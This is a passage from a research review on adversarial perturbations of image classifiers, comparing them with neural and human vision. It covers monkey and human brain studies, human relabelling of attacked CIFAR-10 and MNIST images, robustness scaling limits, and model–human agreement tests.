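Electrodes in human visual cortex are rare, so researchers mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow as a sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. They studied three regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively.

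They fitted 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ones to the scans by linear regression, then attacked the fitted models. The models predicted the brain's responses to new photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones were much more stable under attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, a perturbation could push an ordinary model's predicted response to a face far outside the normal range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect.

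Perturbations made with one ordinary model had little effect on another, so the models' weak points can't all be weak points of the brain. Perturbations made with adversarially trained models transferred better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty allowed these to be larger, they changed the images in recognisable ways. An attack on the face region made pictures look more or less like faces, and an attack on the scene region could turn people into background.

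The study showed no perturbed images to people in the scanner, so it measures the sensitivity of models, not of human cortex. It also assumes that a perturbation too small for people to notice should leave the brain's response nearly unchanged. The monkey recordings are a reason for caution about that assumption, because IT sites responded even to perturbations of size 1. A voxel's response may still change less than a single site's, since a voxel combines the activity of many neurons.

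Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used models fitted to brain scans to generate entire images, and found that these reliably activated the intended regions of human visual cortex. A small perturbation of a photograph would be a much harder test of this control because it changes the image far less.

### Which networks can control neurons

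A model can predict a neuron's responses to photographs without having learned what drives the neuron. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested this in the face patches of two monkeys. They fitted an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to responses to 800 photographs, and at many sites the two networks predicted new responses almost equally well. For the five most reliable sites, they then used each network to alter ten starting photographs in 11 graded steps, from pictures that should suppress the site to ones that should excite it.

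The next day, the researchers showed the monkey the altered pictures and compared the actual responses with the predictions. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean perfect graded control.

| Monkey | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second | 0.711 | 0.308 |

They also made pictures that should excite a site according to one network and suppress it according to the other. The neurons responded as the adversarially trained network predicted.

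Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a later, larger version of these experiments, with five monkeys, ten networks and recordings from two earlier visual areas as well as IT. Adversarially trained networks again gave the best control, whether they were convolutional or based on self-attention. Their pictures emphasised shape, while those from other networks emphasised texture. Reznik and colleagues report that the full study (Prince and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage.

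Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict neural responses well but be poor at controlling them. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. Feature B is a fine-grained pattern with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A regression correctly gives A a weight of 1 but wrongly gives B a weight of 3.

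On photographs, the mistake adds an error of only 0.03, and the correlation between prediction and response stays above 0.999. But an attacker changes the picture in proportion to the weights, so about 90% of the squared size of the change goes into feature B, which doesn't affect the neuron. The neuron therefore responds only 32% as much as it would to a change of the same size in feature A alone.

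This fits the finding that perturbations from ordinary classifiers control other networks but barely influence people's answers. It also means that a weak effect on neurons may reflect a poor model, so the sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured may rise as models improve.

The experiments on controlling neurons do not show how small an image change can be and still affect them. Prince and colleagues report how well they could control the neurons but not the ℓ2 size of the changes, some of which made whole face contours stand out.

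### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues ask how perception can seem so robust when the neurons underlying it are so sensitive. The table compares their results with results from people. The figures for budgets above 1 come from the 2023 experiment in which people chose among nine animals.

| ℓ2 budget | IT sites in the monkey | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Responses already change measurably | 51% correct at detecting the perturbation, with chance at 50% |
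| 2.5 | One site responds to dogs as strongly as to a preferred category | Under 10% of answers name the attacker's target |
| 4.0 | Average budget for such a reversal across 17 sites | Under 10% |
| 10 | Non-preferred pictures drive the sites about 1.4 times as strongly as preferred ones | Just over 10% |

The data in the two columns come from different brains. The perturbations that people failed to detect were fitted to a monkey's neurons, and they may have changed the responses of the people's neurons much less. Yuan and colleagues found that pictures that produced misleading responses in monkey neurons also tended to mislead people, but the perturbations in that study were many times larger.

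The attacks were also unequal, because Guo and colleagues refitted their model to the monkey's neurons for days, whereas the experiment on people used networks that had not been trained on any data from human viewers.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations. Object recognition may be less robust than people generally assume, or an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in the areas that receive their output.

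Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. They argue that there would be one only if a few neurons in IT represented each category, because changing one of them should then change the percept. If a pattern across a large population represents the category instead, one neuron can change its preference with little effect. They also point out that a system can be robust even if its parts are sensitive, and vice versa. They assume that the perturbations did not fool the monkey, which is plausible but untested.

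Averaging the responses of many neurons could protect a decision from small perturbations. Suppose the brain averages N neurons that all respond more to cats than to dogs, and a perturbation of a given size can change any one neuron's response by at most G. If the image changes to which each neuron is most sensitive are at right angles to one another, the same size of perturbation can change the average by at most G/√N, which is a tenth of G for 100 neurons. Averaging does not reduce the difference in response between real cats and real dogs, because that difference is the same in every neuron.

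This protection has a limit. If the directions overlap, with an average cosine of ρ between each pair, the best attack moves the average by

G √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

and however many neurons there are, this never falls below G√ρ. With ρ = 0.01, even ten million neurons reduce the effect only tenfold. Some overlap is unavoidable, since anything that makes a picture more like a cat should excite all of these neurons.

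Averaging of this kind needs no special mechanism for correcting errors, but it does not happen in every large population. The output layer of an ordinary classifier also combines many units, yet tiny perturbations can still determine the label.

The steering experiments by Gaziv and colleagues give this account some support. The researchers could raise activity at one site while changing its neighbours little, so different sites must be sensitive to partly different changes in the image. But they could also drive several sites into a chosen pattern of activity, and an attacker who knew which pattern the brain perceives as a cat might try to produce it directly. Ten sites are too few to tell how much harder this becomes for a whole population.

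Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, which they call degeneracy. This would explain how neurons' responses can change by several σ when a picture looks almost unaltered. However, humans judged how the picture looked, while the neurons were recorded in a monkey.

*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that stimulating high-level visual cortex with small electric currents, guided by a model, significantly changed what two monkeys perceived during a recognition task. Some changes in activity there therefore affect perception despite degeneracy, but it remains unknown whether a small image perturbation can produce one of them.

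There is less evidence that the areas receiving input from inferior temporal cortex (IT) correct errors caused by perturbations. If they did, people should resist perturbations better than a decoder applied directly to the activity of IT neurons. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for human faces altered to look like monkey faces, which misled people on 64% of trials and the decoder on 19%. This is only weak evidence against correction, because the decoder used a small number of monkey neurons and the perturbations were easy to see.

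The 2023 experiment gives some support to the other explanation, that behaviour is less robust than people assume. Its perturbations were not fitted to the viewer, yet they passed the 10% mark at a budget of about 9. In the monkey, four more days of fitting made the perturbations 2.7 times as effective at a budget of 1. If fitting to a person reduced the budget needed by the same factor, the threshold would fall from 9 to about 3.3, well within the ImageNet benchmark's limit. There is no evidence yet that fitting would reduce it that much, and human answers may be much harder to model than the firing of a few neurons.

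The population account explains the recordings better because it needs only the ordinary assumption that many neurons contribute to each decision. It does not show that decisions are robust, since the amount of protection depends on how much the neurons' sensitivities overlap, and nobody has measured that overlap across enough of IT.

One experiment could distinguish these possibilities. A monkey would learn to report image categories by pressing buttons, while experimenters recorded from many IT sites and trained a decoder to read the category from them. They would then use a model of the sites' responses, refitted each day, to design perturbations that fool the decoder, keeping within the size limits used in benchmarks. If neither the decoder nor the monkey changed its answer, the population would appear robust to the best available attack. If the decoder failed but the monkey did not,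 later areas might be correcting the errors, or the monkey might be using neurons that the electrodes had missed. If both failed, the behaviour of at least one primate would be less robust than people assume when they argue from human vision.

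## People labelling the images of a robustness benchmark

If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that people would call it a dog, a classifier with human-like vision will also label it "dog", and a benchmark that keeps the original label will count this as an error. If the permitted perturbations are large enough to change some of the test pictures in this way, no classifier with human-like vision can score 100%. To find out how many pictures are affected, researchers have to show attacked pictures to people and record what they see.

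### Digits that change class within the budget

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two opposite mistakes a classifier can make. It is too sensitive if its answer changes when people's answer does not, which is the familiar adversarial failure, and too insensitive if its answer stays the same when people's answer changes. Robust accuracy penalises only excessive sensitivity, and it rewards a classifier for keeping the original label even when people's answer has changed.

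For a picture x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign it to a different class. If a benchmark allows only perturbations smaller than ε*(x), classifiers can fairly be scored against the original label. If it allows larger ones, at least one allowed version of x belongs to another class, and a classifier that counts as "robust" because it keeps the original label is wrong about that version.

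Tramèr and colleagues looked for such perturbations of the handwritten digits in MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted images of other digits to line them up with the original, and picked the closest. It then changed the original towards that image within the budget. The program did not use a classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

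Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The attack succeeded on a digit if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| Allowed change | Program's success | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 0.3 (about 77/255) | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 (102/255) | 37% | 88% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount (typically 25 of 784) | 55% | not reported |

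People almost never disagreed about the unaltered digits, so careless labelling doesn't fully explain these changes. At 0.4, the person with the editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program, so an automatic search can miss most of the class changes that a budget allows.

A network by Zhang and colleagues came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no perturbation up to 0.4 could change its answer from the correct original label. The proof is valid, but it guarantees the original label even when the perturbation changes which digit people see. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, Tramèr and colleagues found that the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

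Ordinary networks did better on this test than adversarially trained ones. Among the digits that people had relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Networks trained at larger budgets matched people's labels less often, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did so less often than networks with no adversarial training.

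A network can be this insensitive and still read normal digits well. The MNIST network that Ford and colleagues describe, for example, rounds each pixel to black or white, which erases any change of up to 0.4. People see the grey strokes that rounding would remove, but unaltered test digits contain hardly any such strokes, so ignoring them doesn't lower the classifier's accuracy on those digits.

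Tramèr and colleagues give a more general version of this explanation. A tidy dataset contains features that predict the label but don't define the class for people, and some of these features are very hard to perturb. For example, the number of pixels brighter than mid-grey is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits makes some of these clues less reliable, and networks trained this way agreed with people more often. Those also trained to resist large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

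The MNIST budgets are about ten times the CIFAR-10 benchmark's 8/255, so these results show only that the problem can occur. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give individual examples. In one, a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple. They also cite Co and colleagues, who used an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 to make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

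### A predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues ran into the same problem while studying why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled. To find out whether larger networks and more training images would be enough, they fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from the resources used to train it.

They trained eight sizes of one convolutional design, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures from generative models. For a network with N parameters and D training pictures, their main formula is

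loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

These values are for ideal synthetic pictures, with the same statistics as real CIFAR-10 pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the loss never falls below 0.48. To turn a loss into an accuracy under attack, the researchers fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

At a loss of 0.48, this line gives a predicted limit of 89.8%. With images from the better generators actually available, the loss levels off at about 0.56, where the same line gives a limit of about 84%.

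The formula implies that ten times as much computation, divided optimally between network size and data, removes only about a quarter of the loss remaining above the 0.48 limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

Their best network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million pictures, which by their formula took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The estimate for matching human performance is about 700 million times that. The network labelled 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ℓ∞ 8/255, a record at the time.

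### Three researchers and GPT-4 label the failures

A limit below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, that the current training method has a ceiling, or that some of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To test the last possibility, Bartoldson and colleagues had people label the 2,629 test pictures (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack.

The raters were three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images. Each assigned every picture to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The people labelled the pictures in batches of 100 over several days, seeing the attacked version of a picture before the clean one. They were familiar with CIFAR-10 and knew that an attacker had altered the pictures.

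The researchers report a human average of 90.46% on the whole test set, but no person labelled the whole test set. The figure assumes that people would have got all of the network's 7,371 successes right:

- 90.46% of 10,000 pictures is 9,046 correct answers.
- Of these, 7,371 are assumed.
- The remaining 1,675 are the average number that a rater labelled correctly out of 2,629, or 63.7%.

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 correctly (44.1%), which gives it 85.31% on the same assumption.

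The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence, because some correct answers would be lucky guesses. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures (about 284), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these deceptive. In one, for instance, a horse had become a convincing dog. The other invalid pictures were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

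Removing the 727 invalid pictures leaves 9,273. The network's score rises to 7,371/9,273, or 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. The human estimate corresponds to about 1,574 correct answers (83%) on the 1,902 valid pictures that the network got wrong. On the invalid pictures, the raters must have been right about 14% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

Both scores were bound to rise, because the researchers removed only pictures that the network had got wrong and that the raters had mostly got wrong too. They did not check the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. If AutoAttack also changed what some of those show, the network kept the old label when people would have changed theirs, which is the excessive insensitivity Tramèr and colleagues describe. The revised score of 79.49% still counts such cases as successes, so it is probably too high.

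The validity rule also tends to accept pictures with two plausible readings. If a picture could equally be a cat or a dog and all four raters guess between the two with low confidence, there is a 69% chance that at least two will pick the original label, which makes the picture count as valid. However, three people are a small group, and a picture that all three misread might be clear to most others.

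### How many errors the attack caused

Some of the 2,629 pictures are hard to recognise even without an attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and this set contains the most difficult ones. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified 632 of them before any attack. An image that people misread in its clean form provides no evidence about adversarial perturbations.

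The labels for the clean pictures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the attack caused. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the raters' average score was 25% lower on attacked pictures than on the clean versions. If this means 25 percentage points, the clean average was 88.7%, or about 297 errors per rater. If it means a relative drop of 25%, the clean average was 84.9%, or about 396 errors per rater. The average rater made 954 errors on the attacked versions, so the attack added between 558 and 657. About a third of the 954 errors, or somewhat more, would have occurred without the attack.

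The estimated ceiling depends on which of these errors count against it:

| Counted against the ceiling | Pictures out of 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive pictures only | 284 | 97.2% |
| Extra errors after the attack | 558 to 657 | 93.4% to 94.4% |
| All invalid pictures | 727 | 92.7% |
| All errors by the average rater | 954 | 90.5% |

The deceptive pictures come closest to the definition of ε*(x) that Tramèr and colleagues use, which requires a new class and excludes pictures that people cannot label. But classifiers also lose points on a benchmark's unreadable pictures, so the higher counts are more relevant to the best achievable score. The last row is the least suitable limit for machines, because a machine can recognise many small pictures that people find too blurry. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's collected records labels 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

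All of these figures come from perturbations aimed at one particular network, so they are upper limits on human robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their numbers do not represent how people would do against an attack that targeted people. An attack optimised for the raters within the same budget would cause at least as many errors. Judged against the original labels, 90% is therefore an upper estimate of human robust accuracy at 8/255, and the true value could be far lower.

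A machine with human-like vision would face the same difficulty. The benchmark would attack that machine directly, searching for any perturbation that changed its answer, including those that turn a horse into a dog for people. The highest score such a machine could reach is probably lower than the table suggests, because AutoAttack's search against the existing network was not aimed at changing the class people see. On MNIST, the person who deliberately looked for such changes found them for most digits.

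The assumption about the other 7,371 pictures also makes the human figure too high. People would surely mislabel some of them, and each 1% they mislabelled would lower the figure by 0.74 points.

The result weakens the argument that classifiers can be robust at this perturbation budget because human vision is. People had unlimited time and knew about the attack, yet they failed to recover the original label from several hundred pictures whose perturbations were not designed to fool people. If the perturbations changed what the pictures show, the raters made no mistake, but then the benchmark requires classifiers to do something that human vision does not do, and human vision is no evidence that they can do it.

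### Why the two limits may agree by chance

The scaling laws level off at about 90%, which is also roughly the human average. Bartoldson and colleagues consider the two figures consistent and think invalid pictures probably explain both, though the match is weaker evidence than it looks. If they are right, better training could not take a network past this limit without making it less like people.

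The predicted limit depends on the choice of formula. A second formula in the same paper puts the lowest possible loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the straight line then predicts an accuracy of 86.8%. The researchers fitted that line to networks that scored no more than about 75%, and it can't hold for all losses because it predicts an accuracy above 100% when the loss is below 0.34. The scaling laws also use a weaker attack than AutoAttack, which makes the scores about a point higher.

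The human figure could not have fallen below 73.71%, because it includes all of the network's successes, so a value near 90% is not very surprising. After the correction for clean errors, it is closer to 94%. It also depends on which network was attacked, since the raters saw only the pictures that had fooled this one. Perturbations computed on a weaker network would probably have misled people less.

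The explanation has a further problem, because invalid pictures limit a classifier that sees as people do, and a network doesn't have to. The certified MNIST network still gave the original labels to digits that most people would relabel. A CIFAR-10 network might learn to do the same and pass 90%. If real CIFAR-10 networks level off there, the cause might be their design or training method instead.

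Training can even encourage this kind of error. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse which, after the weaker attack used in training, looks like either a dog or a horse. A network trained on such a picture learns to call it a horse. Removing invalid pictures from the training set might therefore help, as they suggest, but they have not tested this.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the labelling for several networks of increasing robustness. If the ceiling comes from the pictures, the ones people mislabel should make up a growing share of the errors as networks improve. They make up a minority of the present network's errors. Invalid pictures account for 28%, and people usually recognise the rest.

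### The best scores in 2026

Classifiers have made little progress towards the estimated ceiling since that work appeared. In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench still listed the 73.71% network first. The top score Bunzel gives, 75.28%, is an AutoAttack result for the same network with an added step called MeanSparse. This step removes small variations in the network's internal features, but it also interferes with the gradients an attacker needs. When the attacker uses a smooth substitute for the step in the gradient calculation, robust accuracy drops to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks the modified network second.

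A vision transformer not listed on that leaderboard does slightly better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean pictures. Their smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack at first. Enlarging the network raised the score to 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long raised it to 72.52%. They reached 74.97% by enlarging the network and training it five times as long.

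Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. The network of Mądry and colleagues, from a 2018 conference, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. By March 2021 the best score was 66.56%, a gain of more than 22 points in about three years. It rose another seven points over the next three years or so. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits much of the recent progress to larger networks and tens of millions of extra training images.

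For ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, the best AutoAttack score in Bunzel's 2026 survey is 62.12%. This may be too high, because the network uses MeanSparse, and stronger attacks lowered the scores of two MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 and 3.1 points.

For ImageNet networks, clean accuracy is a more immediate limit on robust accuracy than invalid pictures are. A network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, and the ten most robust networks average only 77.9% on clean pictures, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary one. Nobody has measured how many ImageNet pictures become invalid at the perturbation size the benchmark allows.

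No larger relabelling of either benchmark's attacked pictures appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest later work, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people. It studied attacks with no norm budget, such as recolouring part of a picture, and asked people how altered the pictures looked. All six attacks produced noticeable changes. But a picture can look altered and still clearly show a horse, so these ratings cannot replace class labels.

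### Budgets that keep the class unchanged

Organisers can repair a benchmark by asking people to label each attacked picture and dropping the invalid ones, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. But AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every network, so the same picture may be invalid when perturbed for one network and valid when perturbed for another. Either people have to label the pictures again for every entry on the leaderboard, or the organisers have to drop every picture that some attack can make invalid.

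Fazlija and colleagues count a changed image as an adversarial example only if most people give it the same label as the original and the classifier gives it a different one. This definition excludes images that deceive most people, but it is less strict about ambiguous images, where a narrow majority may still choose the original class.

Another option is to replace the norm with a measure of distance that matches human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of this kind would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, every picture of a cat would be closer to every other picture of a cat than to any picture of something else, and likewise for all classes. We could then store one labelled example of each class and correctly label any new picture by finding the nearest example. An imperfect measure could still be better than ℓ∞, but researchers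 would have to check it against people.

The simplest fix is to shrink the perturbation budget until it is below ε*(x) for nearly every image. This avoids rewarding a network for ignoring real changes of class, but it also leaves more machine failures untested, because images differ in how much perturbation people can ignore. A budget small enough for a faint bird against the sky is far below the amount of noise people can ignore in a close-up of a truck.

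### How the ceiling falls as the budget grows

For a classifier that sees as people do, the highest possible robust accuracy at a budget of ε is roughly

ceiling(ε) = share of test pictures with ε*(x) > ε

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the ceiling cannot rise as the budget grows. At a budget of zero, the ceiling is the share of pictures whose original label people accept, which is close to 100% for clear pictures with correct labels.

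There are only a few measurements for CIFAR-10. At 8/255, raters judged that about 3% of the pictures had clearly changed class and about 7% had become invalid in some way. An attack designed to change the class would probably produce higher shares. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and work by Tsipras and colleagues in which perturbations of 32/255 moved pictures from one class towards another. People's labels therefore probably change mostly between 8/255 and about 30/255, and some defences that aim for robustness at 32/255 may be too insensitive to real changes of class.

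The fall may also be sudden. On the handmade MNIST digits, people's labels changed for 26% at a budget of 0.3 and for 88% at 0.4. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, doubling the benchmark budget could invalidate much more than another 7% of the pictures, and halving it might leave almost none invalid. Testing this would require collecting people's labels at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255.

The ceiling for ImageNet at 4/255 is harder to guess. Each pixel value can change only half as much as in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which should keep more pictures valid. But the higher resolution lets an attacker draw much finer detail, and many of the 1,000 classes are similar, such as dog breeds that differ in small markings, so a perturbation too weak to make a dog look like a bird might still make one breed of terrier look like another.

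## Whether robust classifiers and people draw the same category boundaries

Adversarially trained networks produce the most effective perturbations yet found for people, so researchers looking for weaknesses in human vision attack one of these networks and show the resulting image to people. This search works only as well as the network's responses match people's. Where they differ, the attack uses part of the allowed perturbation on changes that don't affect people and misses others that would.

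Ordinary test photographs reveal little about either mismatch, because people and good classifiers give nearly all of them the same label. Researchers have therefore designed images to expose the differences.

### Images that make two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, optimised images so that two models would give different answers. Suppose model A should find a 7 in an image and model B a 3. The image's score is then

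score = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability model A gives that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if both models are confident and they disagree. The optimisation starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score upwards.

Researchers don't need to know the correct label to make an image that two models classify differently. At least one model must be wrong, and people's answers afterwards show which one, or that both are. This avoids the problem of invalid images.

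Golan and colleagues made 720 of these images for nine MNIST classifiers, and 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit from 0 to 9 was present. In a second experiment with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, 60 people rated small pictures of objects in the same way. When both models were ordinary networks, people usually couldn't recognize anything in the images. When an ordinary network was paired with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one.

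On MNIST, a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget predicted people's ratings significantly better than one trained with an ℓ∞ budget. Gaziv and colleagues later found the same ranking when they used networks to find perturbations that affect people.

In each experiment, the model that best predicted people's ratings had learned what images of each class look like, as well as how to label them. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks came second, and on the controversial images alone they did about as well as the best model. But no model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a 2026 interview from the Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte says that such tests usually show that all current models are wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others.

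### Different images that a network treats as the same

In research on human perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's internal responses to a photograph at one stage of processing, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same responses at that stage. All later stages then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should be able to recognise the object in the metamer.

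About 20 people in each experiment sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. For all ten ordinary networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and for the last stages they did little better than guessing. Many of these metamers looked like static. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognisable to people, while training on random noise of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs for every network tested.

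More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks of about equal robustness, one redesigned to avoid sampling artefacts and one whose early stage imitates the visual cortex. People recognised the redesigned network's metamers substantially better.

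Unrecognisable metamers are a sign of the excessive insensitivity that Tramèr and colleagues describe. An attack on a network with this insensitivity could miss changes that matter to people. However, the metamers start from noise and can end up very far from the photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that the network also ignores important small changes.

Much of this insensitivity is specific to each network. Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised well were mostly the ones that people recognised well.

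Individual people might have similar quirks, as Kriegeskorte suggested. But Feather and colleagues doubt that recognition systems must have such quirks, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks.

### Robust ImageNet networks compared with 60 people

Reznik and colleagues applied Golan and colleagues' method to four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 4/255. In the earlier work, images that made two robust networks disagree often showed nothing recognisable. Confidently classifying a meaningless picture is clearly a fault, but we learn little from it about where a network places the boundary between lions and dogs.

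To get recognisable objects, they used BigGAN, a program that generates pictures from a list of 128 random numbers and a class setting. An evolutionary search adjusted those numbers, along with two more that set the mixture of the two target classes. In each round, it generated 22 candidate pictures, scored them, and moved towards the better ones. A picture scored well if each network gave a high probability to its own target. The search uses only the networks' outputs, so uninformative gradients do not hinder it.

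The targets came from eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. The four networks form six pairs, and two different classes can be assigned to each pair in 56 ways. Three pictures for each combination made up the 1,008 images that the 60 participants judged. They chose between the two networks' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

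| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255 | Agreement with people on images that targeted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. When people said they were certain, the networks still agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people agreed with them about 93% of the time. The networks' confidence was weakly related to people's answers for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but showed no reliable relation for the two transformers.

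### Why agreement near 50% was not inevitable

The design forces the four networks' average agreement with people to be about 50%. People choose between two answers, one given by each of two networks, so every choice agrees with one network and disagrees with the other.

But it doesn't force each network to score 50%. If one of the four had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating the "human" answers with each network in turn, with a realistic amount of variation. The network that generated the answers matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them.

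The result therefore shows that none of the four networks is clearly closer to people than the others, but not how often the networks differ from people on pictures in general. For example, if two networks each mislabel 1% of pictures, and never the same ones, each is right on 99% of all pictures but on only half of those where they disagree.

Still, images on which robust networks fail are not hard to find. The 2,688 planned searches supplied all but 17 of the 1,008 images. People mostly agreed about what the images showed, so at least one of the two networks usually gave an answer that most people rejected.

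### Agreement when the images targeted other networks

Each of the four networks was also tested on the pictures that targeted pairs of the other three. The design does not fix average agreement with people on these pictures, and it rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, agreed with people significantly more than Swin-L, the most robust. Much of the disagreement on targeted pictures was therefore specific to the targeted network, as it was for metamers.

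Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, a network agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single way of categorizing these images.

The gap of 14 percentage points may be larger than it would be on other pictures. The search selected pictures that divide robust networks, without regard to whether they also divide people, and the 17 networks had similar training to the four it targeted.

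Among the 17 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. With so few networks, a moderate relation could easily go undetected. But the metamer experiment also found no reliable relation among adversarially trained networks, so a network's place on the leaderboard is a poor guide to how well it models a human viewer.

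These results are consistent with successful adversarial training. Training at ℓ∞ 4/255 controls a network's answers only very close to natural photographs, and nearly all of the space between photographs lies outside that range. The generated pictures have no original photograph from which to measure a perturbation, and the search that produced them had no limit on pixel changes. A network could therefore have perfect robust accuracy and still disagree with people about all of these pictures.

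For the same reason, the study is only indirect evidence about the search for small perturbations that fool people. A network may match people's judgments well on images close to photographs and badly on other images. In addition, the networks that have worked best in that search had ℓ2 training, unlike the ones in this study.

### Whether machine concepts have too many dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that adversarial perturbations exist because a network classifies far too many images as, for example, cats. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9.

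To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", stopping as soon as it passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times with different noise, then measure how many dimensions the resulting images fill. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

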